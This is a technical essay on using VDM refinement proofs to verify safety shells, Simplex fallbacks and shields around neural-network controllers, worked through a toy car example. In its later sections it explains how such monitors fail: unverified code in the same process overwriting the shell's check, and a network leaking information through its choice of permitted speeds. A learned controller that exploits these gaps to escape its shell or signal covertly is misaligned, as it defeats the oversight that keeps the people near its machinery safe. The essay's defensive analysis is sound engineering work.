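# Refining a formal specification into code around a learned controller: verified shells and the limits of refinement for neural networks

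## How VDM takes a validated specification to code

The Vienna Development Method (VDM) is a formal method for developing software. Engineers write a mathematical model of what a system should do, check it against what its users want, and then turn it into code in steps, with a proof for each step. A verified shell is conventional, formally specified software that stands between a neural network and the machine it controls and determines which of the network's outputs take effect. Can VDM produce such a shell, and what can still be proved when nobody can write a usable specification of the network itself?

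A learned controller is a trained neural network that maps observations, such as camera images or the distance to the car ahead, to actions, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Its engineers write a fairly short program that multiplies the inputs by large tables of numbers, called weights, and passes the results through simple nonlinear functions, layer after layer. A training procedure sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples or trials to improve a numerical score. The network is a program in a narrow sense, since anyone can read every weight in the file and the arithmetic is exact. But no single weight represents a condition or step that an engineer had in mind. Each output depends on thousands or billions of weights at once, and the file contains no procedure whose purpose someone could state in a line. VDM requires software in which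 each part has a purpose that someone can write down before the part exists.

VDM came out of compiler work. In late 1972, a group at IBM's Vienna laboratory began working on how to derive a compiler systematically from a definition of its programming language, in their case PL/I. Their notation for the definition evolved into the VDM Specification Language (VDM-SL), which has been an ISO standard since 1996 and has an object-oriented extension, VDM++. Cliff Jones's textbook *Systematic Software Development Using VDM* (second edition, 1990) sets out the method for software in general and gives every proof rule as a formula.

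### Writing a specification and checking it

A VDM specification consists of a state and a collection of operations on it. It describes the state using mathematical types (numbers, records, finite sets, sequences, maps from keys to values), without regard to how a computer would store them. An invariant restricts a type to the values that make sense. For example, Jones represents a date as a year and a day number from 1 to 366, with an invariant that allows day 366 only in leap years. Because an invariant can be any logical condition, checking types in VDM may require a proof, whereas a compiler for an ordinary language can use a simple algorithm.

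Each operation has a precondition, which defines the inputs and starting states for which a caller may use it, and a postcondition, which relates the state before to the state after and to any result. Neither describes an algorithm, and a postcondition may leave a choice open, for example by requiring an operation to return a free memory buffer without specifying which one. If a caller breaks the precondition, the implementation may do anything, including fail to terminate.

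It is easy to write a specification of this sort that no program could meet. VDM therefore attaches a proof obligation, a logical statement that somebody has to prove, to every function and operation. For a function f from inputs D to results R, the obligation of satisfiability is

∀d ∈ D · pre-f(d) ⇒ ∃r ∈ R · post-f(d, r)

A specification is satisfiable if every input that the precondition admits has at least one acceptable result. A specification that requires a natural-number square root for every natural number is unsatisfiable, because 2 has none. Satisfiability can also depend on types. An operation that starts with x below 2 and must subtract 2 from it is satisfiable if x is an integer, but not if x is a natural number. Jones concedes that in some cases proving satisfiability is as much work as the implementation, and advises engineers who feel sure of the answer to treat it as an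 item on a review checklist and carry on.

A satisfiable specification can still describe a system that nobody wants. Validation checks the specification against what users want, while verification proves that a design or program meets the specification. Jones argues that because users' wishes are informal, no proof can establish that a specification matches them. The match can only be tested, as a scientific theory is. A mistake in the specification will end up in the code even if every proof is correct.

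A team can validate a specification by trying to prove consequences that ought to hold. Jones, for example, specifies a cipher machine and works out that decoding an encoded message gives back the original only if each column of the code table maps letters one-to-one, so the invariant has to include that condition. The team can also run the model. Postconditions are not executable in general, so the team writes explicit bodies for its functions and operations in the executable part of the language, and an interpreter evaluates the invariants, preconditions and postconditions as it runs test cases. Much of the remaining validation is review by colleagues and future users.

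### The rules of data reification

Refinement is the relation between a specification S and a design C under which C can replace S without any user being able to object. The usual notation is S ⊑ C, or "C refines S". VDM gets from specification to code by two kinds of refinement step. Data reification replaces abstract data, such as a set, with a concrete representation, such as a list. Operation decomposition replaces preconditions and postconditions with program statements. (Jones took the word "reification" after the software engineer Michael Jackson remarked that "refinement" hardly fits the step from a clean abstraction to a messy machine representation.)

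Let A be the set of abstract states and R the set of concrete states. The retrieve function, retr, maps each concrete state to the abstract state it represents. It maps from concrete to abstract because one abstract value usually has many representations. For example, a set of n words corresponds to n! different lists. In the formulas below, r is the concrete state before an operation and r′ is the state after it. The abstract operation has precondition pre-A and postcondition post-A, and the corresponding concrete operation has pre-R and post-R.

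The retrieve function must be total, so that every concrete state represents an abstract state. If retr is undefined for some concrete states, the designer has to tighten the invariant on R to exclude them.

Adequacy is the converse requirement, that every abstract state has at least one representation:

∀a ∈ A · ∃r ∈ R · retr(r) = a

The initial states must correspond:

retr(r₀) = a₀

Two rules then apply to each operation. The domain rule is

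∀r ∈ R · pre-A(retr(r)) ⇒ pre-R(r)

Wherever a caller could use the abstract operation, the caller can use the concrete one. The precondition may only weaken. For the result rule, let a stand for retr(r) and a′ for retr(r′), the abstract states before and after. The rule then reads

∀r, r′ ∈ R · post-R(r, r′) ∧ pre-A(a) ⇒ post-A(a, a′)

When the abstract precondition holds, any change the concrete operation makes, seen through the retrieve function, is one the abstract postcondition allows. Refinement may therefore strengthen the postcondition but not weaken it.

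A concrete postcondition that is always false would pass the result rule trivially, because an implication with a false left-hand side is true. The satisfiability obligation rules this out, and it must be proved again for every concrete operation.

In Jones's experience, the checks on the state catch more serious errors than the proofs about operations do. For example, in a student project on the book's spell-checker example, the students stored the dictionary as nested tables indexed by letter, so that "and" and "ant" shared the path a–n, and a word ended where its path ended. This design could not hold both "an" and "and", so it failed the adequacy check, and the students had to add an end-of-word marker to every table.

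### A worked example

Jones uses an operating system's pool of free memory buffers to show how reification handles choice. Each buffer has an identifier of type Bid. The specification treats the pool as a set, us, with one operation that hands out a free buffer and one that takes a buffer back.

```
us : Bid-set, initially { }

OBTAIN () res : Bid
  pre   us ≠ { }
  post  res ∈ us  ∧  us′ = us − {res}

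RELEASE (b : Bid)
  pre   b ∉ us
  post  us′ = us ∪ {b}
```

The designer represents the pool as a list, l, with the invariant that no identifier occurs twice. Here ⌢ joins two lists and elems gives the set of a list's elements.

```
l : Bid*, without duplicates, initially [ ]

OBTAIN1 () res : Bid
  pre   l ≠ [ ]
  post  l = [res] ⌢ l′

RELEASE1 (b : Bid)
  pre   b ∉ elems l
  post  l′ = l ⌢ [b]
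```

The retrieve function is retr(l) = elems l. It is total, since every finite list has a set of elements. Adequacy holds because the members of any finite set can be listed without duplicates, as the invariant requires. The initial states correspond because elems [ ] = { }. Both concrete operations are satisfiable because OBTAIN1 only shortens a duplicate-free list and RELEASE1 appends b only when b is absent.

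The domain rule holds for OBTAIN1 because a list whose set of elements is non-empty is itself non-empty. It also holds for returning a buffer, because the two preconditions are the same once retr is replaced by its definition. The result rule for RELEASE1 reduces to elems (l ⌢ [b]) = elems l ∪ {b}, a basic law of lists.

The result rule for OBTAIN1 takes slightly more work to prove. The abstract postcondition requires that res ∈ elems l and that elems l′ = elems l − {res}. Assume l = [res] ⌢ l′. The first condition holds because res is the head of l. For the second, elems l = {res} ∪ elems l′, and the invariant on l guarantees that res does not occur again in l′, so removing res leaves elems l′.

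Without the invariant, the proof fails at that line. If the list is [3, 5, 3], for example, OBTAIN1 hands out buffer 3 and leaves [5, 3], which still represents the set {3, 5}. Two calls later it hands out buffer 3 again, and two programs are writing to the same memory.

The abstract OBTAIN allowed any free buffer, while OBTAIN1 always takes the one at the head of the list. The result rule permits this because callers who relied only on the specification could not assume they would get a particular buffer. Refinement can narrow the choices that the specification left open, but a design that returned a buffer outside the pool would violate the rule.

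These rules do reject some designs that no user could fault. Jones's example is a symbol table whose specification gives each new symbol any unused address. An implementer stores the symbols in a list and uses each symbol's position as its address. The behaviour is acceptable, yet adequacy fails, because a table with gaps between its addresses corresponds to no list. For such cases Jones replaces the retrieve function with a relation rel(a, r), drops adequacy, adapts the domain rule and changes the result rule to

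rel(a, r) ∧ pre-A(a) ∧ post-R(r, r′) ⇒ ∃a′ ∈ A · post-A(a, a′) ∧ rel(a′, r′)

For every step the concrete operation can take, the abstract operation has a matching step. The proofs are harder, mostly because of the "there exists", and Jones reserves this version for the rare developments that need it.

### From operations to program statements

After reification, the data use types that the programming language offers, but each operation is still only specified by a precondition and a postcondition. Operation decomposition turns each specification into code. Its rules concern statements of the form {pre} S {post}, which mean that if the program S starts in any state satisfying pre, it terminates, and its starting and final states together satisfy post.

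Jones illustrates them with multiplication by repeated addition. The operation MULT must set r to m·n for any integers m and n. A loop that counts up to m is simple to write if m is never negative, so the designer splits the task. COPYPOS makes copies mp and nn, flipping both signs when m is negative, and its postcondition is that mp ≥ 0 and mp·nn = m·n. POSMULT has the precondition mp ≥ 0 and must set r to mp·nn. At this stage neither part has any code. The rule for sequences nevertheless lets the designer prove the split correct:

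```
from   {pre1} S1 {pre2 ∧ post1}   and   {pre2} S2 {post2}
infer  {pre1} (S1 ; S2) {post1 | post2}
```

post1 | post2 means that some intermediate state links the two postconditions. COPYPOS must establish the precondition of POSMULT, and their combined effect must give r = m·n, which it does.

POSMULT then becomes a loop: set t and r to 0, and while t ≠ mp, add 1 to t and nn to r. The rule for loops is

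```
from   {inv ∧ test} S {inv ∧ sofar}
infer  {inv} while test do S {inv ∧ ¬test ∧ (sofar ∨ iden)}
```

with the side condition that the test always has a defined value. Here inv is a condition that holds before and after each pass, in this case r = t·nn and t ≤ mp. The relation sofar connects the state before any number of passes to the state after them, and has to be well-founded, which rules out an endless run; iden covers a loop that makes no passes at all. When the loop stops, t = mp, so r = mp·nn. It does stop, because t climbs towards a fixed mp. With a negative mp it would run for ever, and the precondition of POSMULT is there to exclude that case.

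A further rule allows weakening. If a program meets a specification, it also meets any specification with a narrower precondition or a looser postcondition. This is the earlier relation ⊑, applied to operations on the same state.

### Chaining steps and replacing parts

Two properties let the proofs of many small development steps add up to a proof about the whole. One is transitivity: if S ⊑ C and C ⊑ D, then S ⊑ D. Jones relies on it without stating it as a theorem, by letting each stage of development use only the result of the stage before and never the original specification. It follows from the reification rules. Suppose R₁ represents A through retr₁, and R₂ represents R₁ through retr₂. Applying retr₂ and then retr₁ takes R₂ to A. This composite function is total because both of its parts are, and it is adequate because every abstract state has a representation in R₁, which in turn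 has one in R₂. It also matches the initial states. By the domain rules, pre-A implies pre-R₁, which implies pre-R₂. Now take a change that satisfies post-R₂ from a state where pre-A holds. Since pre-A gives pre-R₁, the result rule between R₁ and R₂ yields post-R₁, and the result rule between A and R₁ then yields post-A. Getting pre-R₁ from pre-A requires a domain rule, so a development that checked results but not preconditions could not chain its steps.

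The other property is monotonicity. Let F(S) be a program that contains a component S. If S ⊑ C, then F(S) ⊑ F(C), so when an engineer refines a component, the new program refines the old one. Jones notes that every programming construct in the book has this property. It lets one programmer write COPYPOS and another write POSMULT without talking to each other. Without it, the correctness of a design step would depend on how someone later codes the parts, and errors would surface long after people had built on them, as they do in testing. The B method and Event-B, two related refinement methods, depend on both properties.

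Monotonicity matters most for a network inside a shell, because it would let engineers prove the whole system once, with a specification in place of the network, and then substitute any component that refines that specification. However, Jones's book covers what a program computes but not its performance, and it leaves parallelism as a research topic. A controller would soon run into both limits, because it has deadlines and runs alongside a physical process that continues while it computes.

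### How people use VDM

Jones never expected engineers to write every proof in full. In his "rigorous" approach, they state the proof obligations explicitly, judge how much detail each proof needs, and can write a fully formal proof when doubt arises. Many industrial projects do much less. They write the model, validate it by executing it, and then code by hand.

The usual example is the firmware of Sony's Mobile FeliCa chip, which lets Japanese phones serve as train tickets and electronic money. *The Application of VDM (Vienna Development Method) to the Industrial Development* (Kurita, 2015) describes a project of three years and three months with 50 to 60 people, none of whom knew formal methods at the start. Nobody could recall chips already inside phones, and chips from several manufacturers had to behave identically. The team wrote 677 pages of VDM++, about 100,000 lines, of which some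 60,000 were test cases. Its programmers then wrote about 110,000 lines of C and C++ by hand for a single chip, because the C++ or Java that VDMTools could generate from the model did not suit the development environment for a secure chip.

Before integration testing, the project had found 440 errors in the specification: 162 while writing it, 116 by executing and unit-testing it, 93 in reviews and 69 in exchanges with the firmware engineers. The test engineers ran the same scripts on the executable model and on the chips, and the chips went through about 7,000 black-box tests and 100 million random ones. Of the errors in the firmware, Kurita traces 2 per cent to missing or unclear text in the specification and 16.3 per cent to engineers who overlooked or misunderstood something in it. Another 81.5 per cent had nothing to do with the specification. Kurita attributes the misunderstandings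 to readers' difficulty in telling the specification proper from the code added only to make it executable.

Those are good numbers for validation, but they come from the engineers who ran the project, as does the earlier favourable account in *Application of a Formal Specification Language in the Development* (Kurita, Chiba and Nakatsugawa, 2008). Without a comparison project, it is hard to say how many errors a specification in plain Japanese would have let through. The numbers are not evidence about refinement, because the project relied on testing to link the VDM++ model to the C code. Kurita also still lists checking that a specification fulfils its requirements as a problem for future work.

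Generating the code automatically removes the programmer's slips but requires trust in the generator instead. In the Aarhus University technical report *Automated translation of VDM-SL to JML-annotated Java*, Tran-Jørgensen (2017) describes the generated program as an intended refinement of the model, made in one step instead of many proved ones, and acknowledges that the VDM generators of the time did not guarantee its correctness. To address this, the report's translator turns the model's contracts (invariants, preconditions, postconditions and type constraints) into annotations in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which a separate tool, OpenJML, checks while the program runs. The annotations are written as comments, which the ordinary Java compiler ignores, so a team can also ship the program without the checks and their overhead.

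This is much weaker than a refinement proof, because a runtime check covers only the executions that happen. Nobody had defined the translation formally either; Tran-Jørgensen tested its rules by running example models through OpenJML. Since the same tool generates the code and the checks, a misreading of VDM's semantics could end up in both. For a shell in front of moving machinery, another problem is that a check fails in the middle of the action, and something still has to decide what the machine does next.

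*Reasoning about VDM Developments using The VDM Support Tool in Mural* (Bicarregui and Ritchie, 1992) describes an early tool for these proofs. The user links an abstract specification to a concrete one with a retrieve function. The tool then generates the domain and result obligations, and a proof assistant helps the user prove them. In the paper's example, an address book starts as a map from names to addresses and becomes a list of pairs in which no name occurs twice. Mural did not support operation decomposition, so its support stopped short of code.

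More recent work has concentrated on the consistency of a single model. A proof obligation generator reads a specification and lists the conditions it must meet to make sense, such as never dividing by zero, looking up a missing key or breaking an invariant. VDM tools have long done this well for functions but badly for operations with explicit bodies, partly because engineers were originally expected to justify operations by refinement. *Towards Operation Proof Obligation Generation for VDM* (Battle and Larsen, 2025) extends the technique to such bodies. Its generator follows each path through an operation, records every assignment, and produces a separate obligation for each path that reaches an expression that could fail. If an operation with the precondition sv > a returns 1/(sv − a), the obligation is that sv − a ≠ 0 for every combination of argument and state that satisfies the precondition.

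On 50 example specifications the generator produced more than 5,500 obligations. The share marked "Unchecked", because the generator lacked enough information about the state, fell from about 21 per cent to 9.6 per cent. QuickCheck, an automatic checker, failed 811 of the obligations, mostly in operations that lacked an obvious constraint. In a noughts-and-crosses model it found a subtly weak precondition that had gone unnoticed. Loops are still experimental even when the author supplies an invariant, exceptions are too complex for the tool, and VDM++ remains unsolved. Battle and Larsen also point out that VDM has no full proof theory for explicit operations, so they have no standard for judging the generator itself. These obligations do not relate one model to a more concrete one, so the reification rules still need their own proofs.

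Another route is to translate the specification into a language with a stronger prover. Winstanley and Freitas, in *vdm2dafny*, translate VDM-SL into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that passes proof obligations to automatic solvers. Dafny can also translate a verified program to C#, so the path from specification to running code is short. Their tool builds on an earlier translator from VDM to Isabelle/HOL, an interactive proof assistant. It handles about 90 per cent of VDM's expression forms by direct correspondence, but it does not yet translate state, because Dafny has no mutable global variables and none of the encodings that Winstanley and Freitas tried satisfied them. This is a serious gap for a shell, which would have to store at least what the machine was doing a moment earlier. A Dafny proof also counts as a proof about the VDM model only if the translator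 preserved the model's meaning, and the final step to C# relies on Dafny's compiler being correct.

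## The view that only the shell needs a specification

The simplest way to use these methods with a learned controller is to apply them only to the shell around it. Engineers specify the shell and prove it correct, but leave the network's behavior to training. They don't have to explain what each weight does, because the proof doesn't involve the weights.

Hospitals already rely on this arrangement, with the patient as the unverifiable component. After major surgery, a patient may press a button to get morphine from a pump when the pain gets bad. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Lui Sha uses this example to argue that engineers can include components they cannot verify, provided that simple, verified software limits what those components can cause (Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*). The same reasoning applies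 to a neural network.

### The argument from monotonicity

Let S be the safety specification for the whole controller, N the trained network, and Shell(X) the shell with component X in the network's place. Let Any be the unconstrained specification, which a component meets if it finishes in time and returns a value of the right type. The argument then takes four lines.

```
1.  S ⊑ Shell(Any)           proved once, by reasoning about the shell
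2.  Any ⊑ N                  N finishes in time and returns the right type
3.  Shell(Any) ⊑ Shell(N)    from 2, because Shell is monotonic
4.  S ⊑ Shell(N)             from 1 and 3, because ⊑ is transitive
```

Nearly all the work is in line 1, where the designer treats the network as an opponent that always returns the worst permitted value and shows that the shell still meets S. Back and von Wright (1997), in *Refinement Calculus*, describe programs in these terms, as contracts between agents. A specification leaves some choices to another agent, and the program has to reach its goal however that agent chooses. They also prove the monotonicity rule behind line 3 in a general form that does not depend on features specific to VDM.

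The result is a valid refinement relation for a system containing a neural network, but it establishes almost nothing about the network. A network with random, untrained weights refines Any, and so does a program that always returns the same number, so the four lines would be the same whether training had gone perfectly or never happened.

Defenders of this view see that as its main advantage. Developers retrain networks often, and a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next. Line 1 does not mention N, so it still holds for every new version, and engineers only have to recheck line 2.

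Line 3 depends on how the engineers write the shell, because some ways of combining specifications do not preserve refinement. *Pointfree Factorization of Operation Refinement* cites Groves's observation that the principal operators of the schema calculus in Z, another formal notation, are not monotonic. An engineer who joined shell and network with such operators could prove lines 1 and 2 and still be unable to conclude line 4. Writing the shell as a program that calls the network avoids this problem.

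### A car in VDM-SL

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) use a "cartoonishly simplified" example that is small enough to work through in full. A car at position p on a line must keep p > 0, as if a wall stood at 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly and instantly. It runs at least once every T seconds, and v stays constant between runs.

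A control envelope is a specification that permits every action proved safe in a state and leaves the choice among them open. Here the envelope is p + T·v > 0. When v is negative, the car can travel at most T·|v| towards the wall before the controller runs again, and the envelope requires this distance to be less than p.

In VDM-SL, the safety specification, the unconstrained specification and the shell look like this:

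```
values
  T = 0.5

operations
  SAFE (p : real) v : real
    pre   p > 0
    post  p + T * v > 0

  ANY (p : real) u : real
    pre   p > 0
    post  true

  SHELL : real ==> real
  SHELL (p) ==
    ( dcl u : real := ANY(p);
      if p + T * u > 0 then return u else return 0 )
    pre   p > 0
```

Here S is SAFE, which is satisfiable because v = 0 meets its postcondition whenever p > 0. SAFE and SHELL use the same data, so the retrieve function is the identity. They also have the same precondition, p > 0, so the domain rule holds. SHELL may call ANY because ANY has that precondition too.

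It remains to prove the result rule, which requires the value v that SHELL returns to satisfy p + T·v > 0. If the test succeeds, SHELL returns u, and the test has already established that p + T·u > 0. If the test fails, SHELL returns 0, so p + T·v = p, which is positive by the precondition. The proof assumes only that u is a real number, because ANY's postcondition, `true`, guarantees nothing more. Any operation that returns a real number for every positive p can therefore replace ANY.

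Suppose T = 0.5 and p = 2. If the network proposes v = −5, the test gives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the shell rejects the proposal and returns 0. If it proposes v = −3, the test gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the shell passes −3 to the motor. Half a second later the car is at 0.5, and the shell accepts only velocities above −1.

This proof covers one call. To prove safety over a whole journey, the engineers also need an argument about motion, which they have to make outside VDM. At a time t after the call, with t between 0 and T, the car is at p + t·v. If v is zero or positive, its position never drops below p. If v is negative, its position is lowest at t = T, and the envelope keeps it above zero there. The next call therefore starts with p > 0, and the same argument applies. Prebet and colleagues prove this for any number of cycles in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover whose logic handles programs and differential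 equations together.

The value of T, 0.5 seconds, is an assumption about the world. Suppose that another task holds up the processor and the real delay is 0.8 seconds. The shell still calculates with 0.5 and passes −3. The car reaches the wall after two thirds of a second, and its position in the model when the controller next runs is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. The VDM proof contains no mistake, and line 4 is still true. SHELL returned a velocity that satisfies SAFE, but the postcondition of SAFE no longer describes a safe velocity. A faulty position sensor or slipping wheels would have the same effect.

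### What the network still has to do

Even with the postcondition `true`, the proof relied on four facts: ANY returned, its value was a real number, the call left p unchanged, and the motor received the velocity that SHELL returned. Somebody has to establish each of these for the actual network and the machine it runs on.

Most networks used as controllers perform a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so they certainly finish, but how long they take depends on the processor, the memory and whatever else is running. A shell can use a timer to avoid relying on the network to finish in time. In VDM-SL, the designer changes ANY's result type from `real` to the optional type `[real]`, which adds the value `nil`, and uses `nil` to mean that no result came in time. SHELL then returns 0 when it gets `nil`. Meeting the deadline now depends on the timer and the scheduler, which are both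 conventional software, instead of on the network.

The type of the result is more treacherous than it looks. VDM's real numbers are mathematical ones, whereas a processor uses floating-point numbers, which include infinities and a special value called not-a-number, the result of operations such as 0/0. Ordering comparisons with not-a-number always come out false, so the shell above falls through to its else branch and stops the car. But suppose a programmer writes the test the other way round:

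```
if p + T * u <= 0 then return 0 else return u
```

The two versions behave identically for real numbers, but this one sends not-a-number to the motor when given not-a-number. Both versions let through positive infinity and a velocity of ten million metres per second, because the envelope has no upper limit. The remedy is to define a narrower type, with an invariant that bounds the velocity, and have the shell check values against that type before it does any arithmetic.

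Memory is a bigger problem, because allowing the network any output is not the same as allowing it any behaviour. ANY may choose any value for u, but it may not change anything else. Back and von Wright use *chaos* for a looser statement, which may end in any state. If the network could behave like that, it might change the shell's copy of p from 2 to 1,000 and then propose −5. The test would compute 1,000 − 2.5, the result would be positive, and the car would hit the wall. *Abort* is looser still and stands for a complete loss of control. No postcondition holds after *abort*, and nothing the shell runs afterwards can restore one.

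A VDM operation cannot change its caller's variables through a stray pointer, but C++ code running in the same process as the shell can. The network's weights are only numbers, so the danger comes from the library that runs the network, which may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of unverified code. A shell in the same process cannot protect against this, because the faulty code can overwrite the shell's check as easily as its data.

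Something outside the network and the shell has to keep them separate. Sha puts the unverified component and the simple one in separate virtual machines, and requires engineers to prove that the unverified side cannot corrupt the simple component or the software around it, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for. Sha's group was also working on putting the simple component on a separate configurable chip, where faults in the operating system could not reach it. With such a barrier, any fault on the network's side reaches the shell as an unexpected value or no value, and the shell can handle both.

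The shell must also be the only route to the actuators. If the network's process can write to the same vehicle bus as the shell, the motor may receive commands from both, and the proof covers only the shell's commands.

So Any ⊑ N is mostly a claim about schedulers, number formats, memory protection and wiring. Establishing it is not trivial, but engineers know how to do it, and they don't need to understand the network.

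### The fallback controller

The toy car makes the fallback look too easy because it can stop instantly. A car that approaches the wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2·5) = 40 metres to stop. If the controller runs every half second, letting the network hold its speed for one more cycle takes another 10 metres. The shell can therefore allow this only while the wall is more than 50 metres away. A shell that checked only for a collision within the next half second would still allow it at 11 metres, when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

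The else branch of the proof thus needs a set of states from which the fallback controller keeps the system safe indefinitely, not just a default that looks harmless. The shell may pass an action only if the system will still be in that set when the shell next runs. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) calls this set the recoverable region.

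In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), Sha described the Simplex architecture, which switches between an unverified high-performance controller and a simple, verified one. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis written under Sha, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to Maderbacher and colleagues, its original purpose was to let engineers safely upgrade control systems while they were in operation, which is the benefit claimed in line 1 of the argument.

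Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified object that can reorder items but not add, delete or alter them. A timer limits how long the program may take, and a simple check tests whether the finished list is in order. If the program runs late or the check fails, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The combination sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a human could take the fast program's place.

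Control commands are harder to check than sorting results, because there is often no test for whether a steering command is correct. Sha's shell instead rejects any command that might take the system outside the region that the simple controller can stabilise, and accepts the rest. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight controller is elaborate, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one could take over. Sha's evidence for the secondary controller is more than 25 years of service, which is reassuring but does not prove it correct.

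Maderbacher and colleagues note that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, and that there is no guarantee without the verification. Verification is hard because no algorithm can decide in general which states a system with both digital and continuous parts will reach. Tools therefore overestimate the set of reachable states. As the overestimates add up, the region that a tool can prove recoverable shrinks, and the shell interrupts the network unnecessarily.

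They address this by doing part of the proof during operation. When the advanced controller is about to leave the known region, the fallback takes over, and a tool analyses whether the fallback could have maintained safety from the states ahead. If so, the tool adds those states to the region, and the shell no longer interferes there. If not, it searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known region. The safety guarantee holds throughout, for any advanced controller.

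The design of backup controllers is still unfinished. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) complain that existing methods set no deadline for bringing a system back on course and do not try to maximize the safe operating region.

### Monitors and shields

The shell in the VDM example is a monitor, which replaces the network's action with the fallback action when the network's action fails the test. This can waste information, because many networks give a probability to each of several actions. Suppose that at p = 2 a network gives −5 a probability of 0.6, −3 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.1. A monitor rejects −5 and stops the car. A shield restricts the network's choice to safe actions, so the car goes ahead at −3.

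Both designs refine SAFE because every velocity that either allows satisfies the envelope. But a shield needs at least one safe action in every reachable state. This is the satisfiability obligation from VDM again, and the action 0 discharges it in the toy example.

The envelope for the toy car took one line of algebra. For more complicated systems, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute the shield automatically. Their method takes a safety specification in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events, and a finite abstraction of the environment, which lists how the environment may respond to each action. It combines the two into a game. On each turn the environment picks an observation and then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the play ever breaks the specification. The algorithm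 finds the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions that keep the game in those states.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litres a second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing drains. The algorithm computed this limit, which was not in the specification, by looking ahead. A shell for a car with real brakes would also have to look ahead.

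Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves at least one action available and enforces the specification as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, and the guarantee no longer holds.

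The word "shield" refers to two arrangements. A preemptive shield gives the network a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield replaces the network's choice if it is unsafe, and amounts to a monitor if the replacement is always the same fallback. A post-posed shield works with an already trained network without changing it. If the network ranks its actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

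A network that learns behind a shield apparently does not become safe itself. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training, but in most of the experiments their final policies behaved less safely without the shield than policies that had trained without one. This happened even when the shield penalised the agent for every action it blocked. The result comes from only one game, but it is consistent with the argument, which does not depend on N being safe. It is also a reason not to treat the shield as a spare precaution on a network that will probably behave safely anyway.

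The shield in that study also computes its answers while the system runs, with no upper limit on how long this takes. The authors recommend it only where the system can wait. A car with half a second between decisions would need a shield whose answers are computed in advance, or a test as quick to compute as p + T·u > 0.

Recent tools have made shields easier to build. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that connects their shield generator, Tempest, to the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. For each state and action, it computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold that the user sets. In the paper's sample code, the threshold is 5 per cent over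 the next 15 steps.

With a threshold above zero, the shield no longer refines a specification that forbids unsafe states. The threshold also applies to each decision separately. An agent that took a 5 per cent risk of entering an unsafe state at every step would more likely than not enter one within 14 steps, since its chance of avoiding them all that time is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. In some states every action's risk exceeds the threshold, and TempestPy's preemptive shield then allows the least risky actions. Users who want a worst-case guarantee can replace the probabilities in the model with an adversary's choices.

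The user still has to write the model and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. This function closely resembles VDM's retrieve function. In TempestPy the user writes it in ordinary Python, and if it places the car one square from its real position, the shield will apply a correct rule to the wrong position.

### Safety without progress

The program `return 0` refines SAFE without a network, because a car that never moves satisfies the specification. If a badly trained network proposes −5 every time, the shell keeps the car parked at p = 2 forever, and S ⊑ Shell(N) still holds.

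Progress can be added to S as a requirement with a time limit. Without the limit, the shell could not enforce it, because a shell must step in before a rule is broken, and a requirement that the car should *eventually* arrive is never broken at any particular moment. Maderbacher and colleagues handle requirements of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow within t seconds", which fail at a definite time. The shell can track the elapsed time and hand over to the fallback while there is still time to meet the limit.

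The fallback must then be able to do the job, because the shell can guarantee only as much progress as its fallback can make. In Sha's sorting example, the fallback is Bubble Sort, which can do the whole job. The system therefore guarantees a finished list as well as a correct one, and engineers can improve the guaranteed speed by verifying a faster fallback. For a car, a simple proved controller may be able to brake, hold a lane or perhaps pull over within 30 seconds. Nobody has one that can drive across a city, which is why engineers wanted a network in the first place.

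Defenders can accept this and measure the rest. Engineers can record how often the shell intervenes and how long journeys take, and retrain the network if the results are poor, without putting safety at risk in the meantime. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that good performance, the whole reason for using the network, has to be established by testing.

The argument does not cover some requirements, such as confidentiality, that have nothing to do with progress. Back and von Wright prove that S ⊑ C holds exactly when C satisfies every pair of precondition and postcondition that S satisfies. Each pair concerns one run at a time, but confidentiality depends on comparing runs, because an observer should see the same thing whatever the value of the secret.

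Suppose the network receives a camera image showing whether anyone is in the car, and at p = 2 it chooses −3.1 if the car is occupied and −3.2 if it is empty. The envelope admits every velocity above −4, so both pass, and anyone with a speed gun can tell whether the car is occupied. Refinement lets a design make such choices, as the buffer pool did, and does not restrict what they depend on.

Rounding the output to a few permitted speeds would still let the network leak information. With four speeds and a decision every half second, it could signal 2 bits per decision whenever all four were safe, or up to 14,400 bits an hour. Withholding the camera image from the network would stop the leak, but no postcondition on v can express that restriction on the network's inputs.

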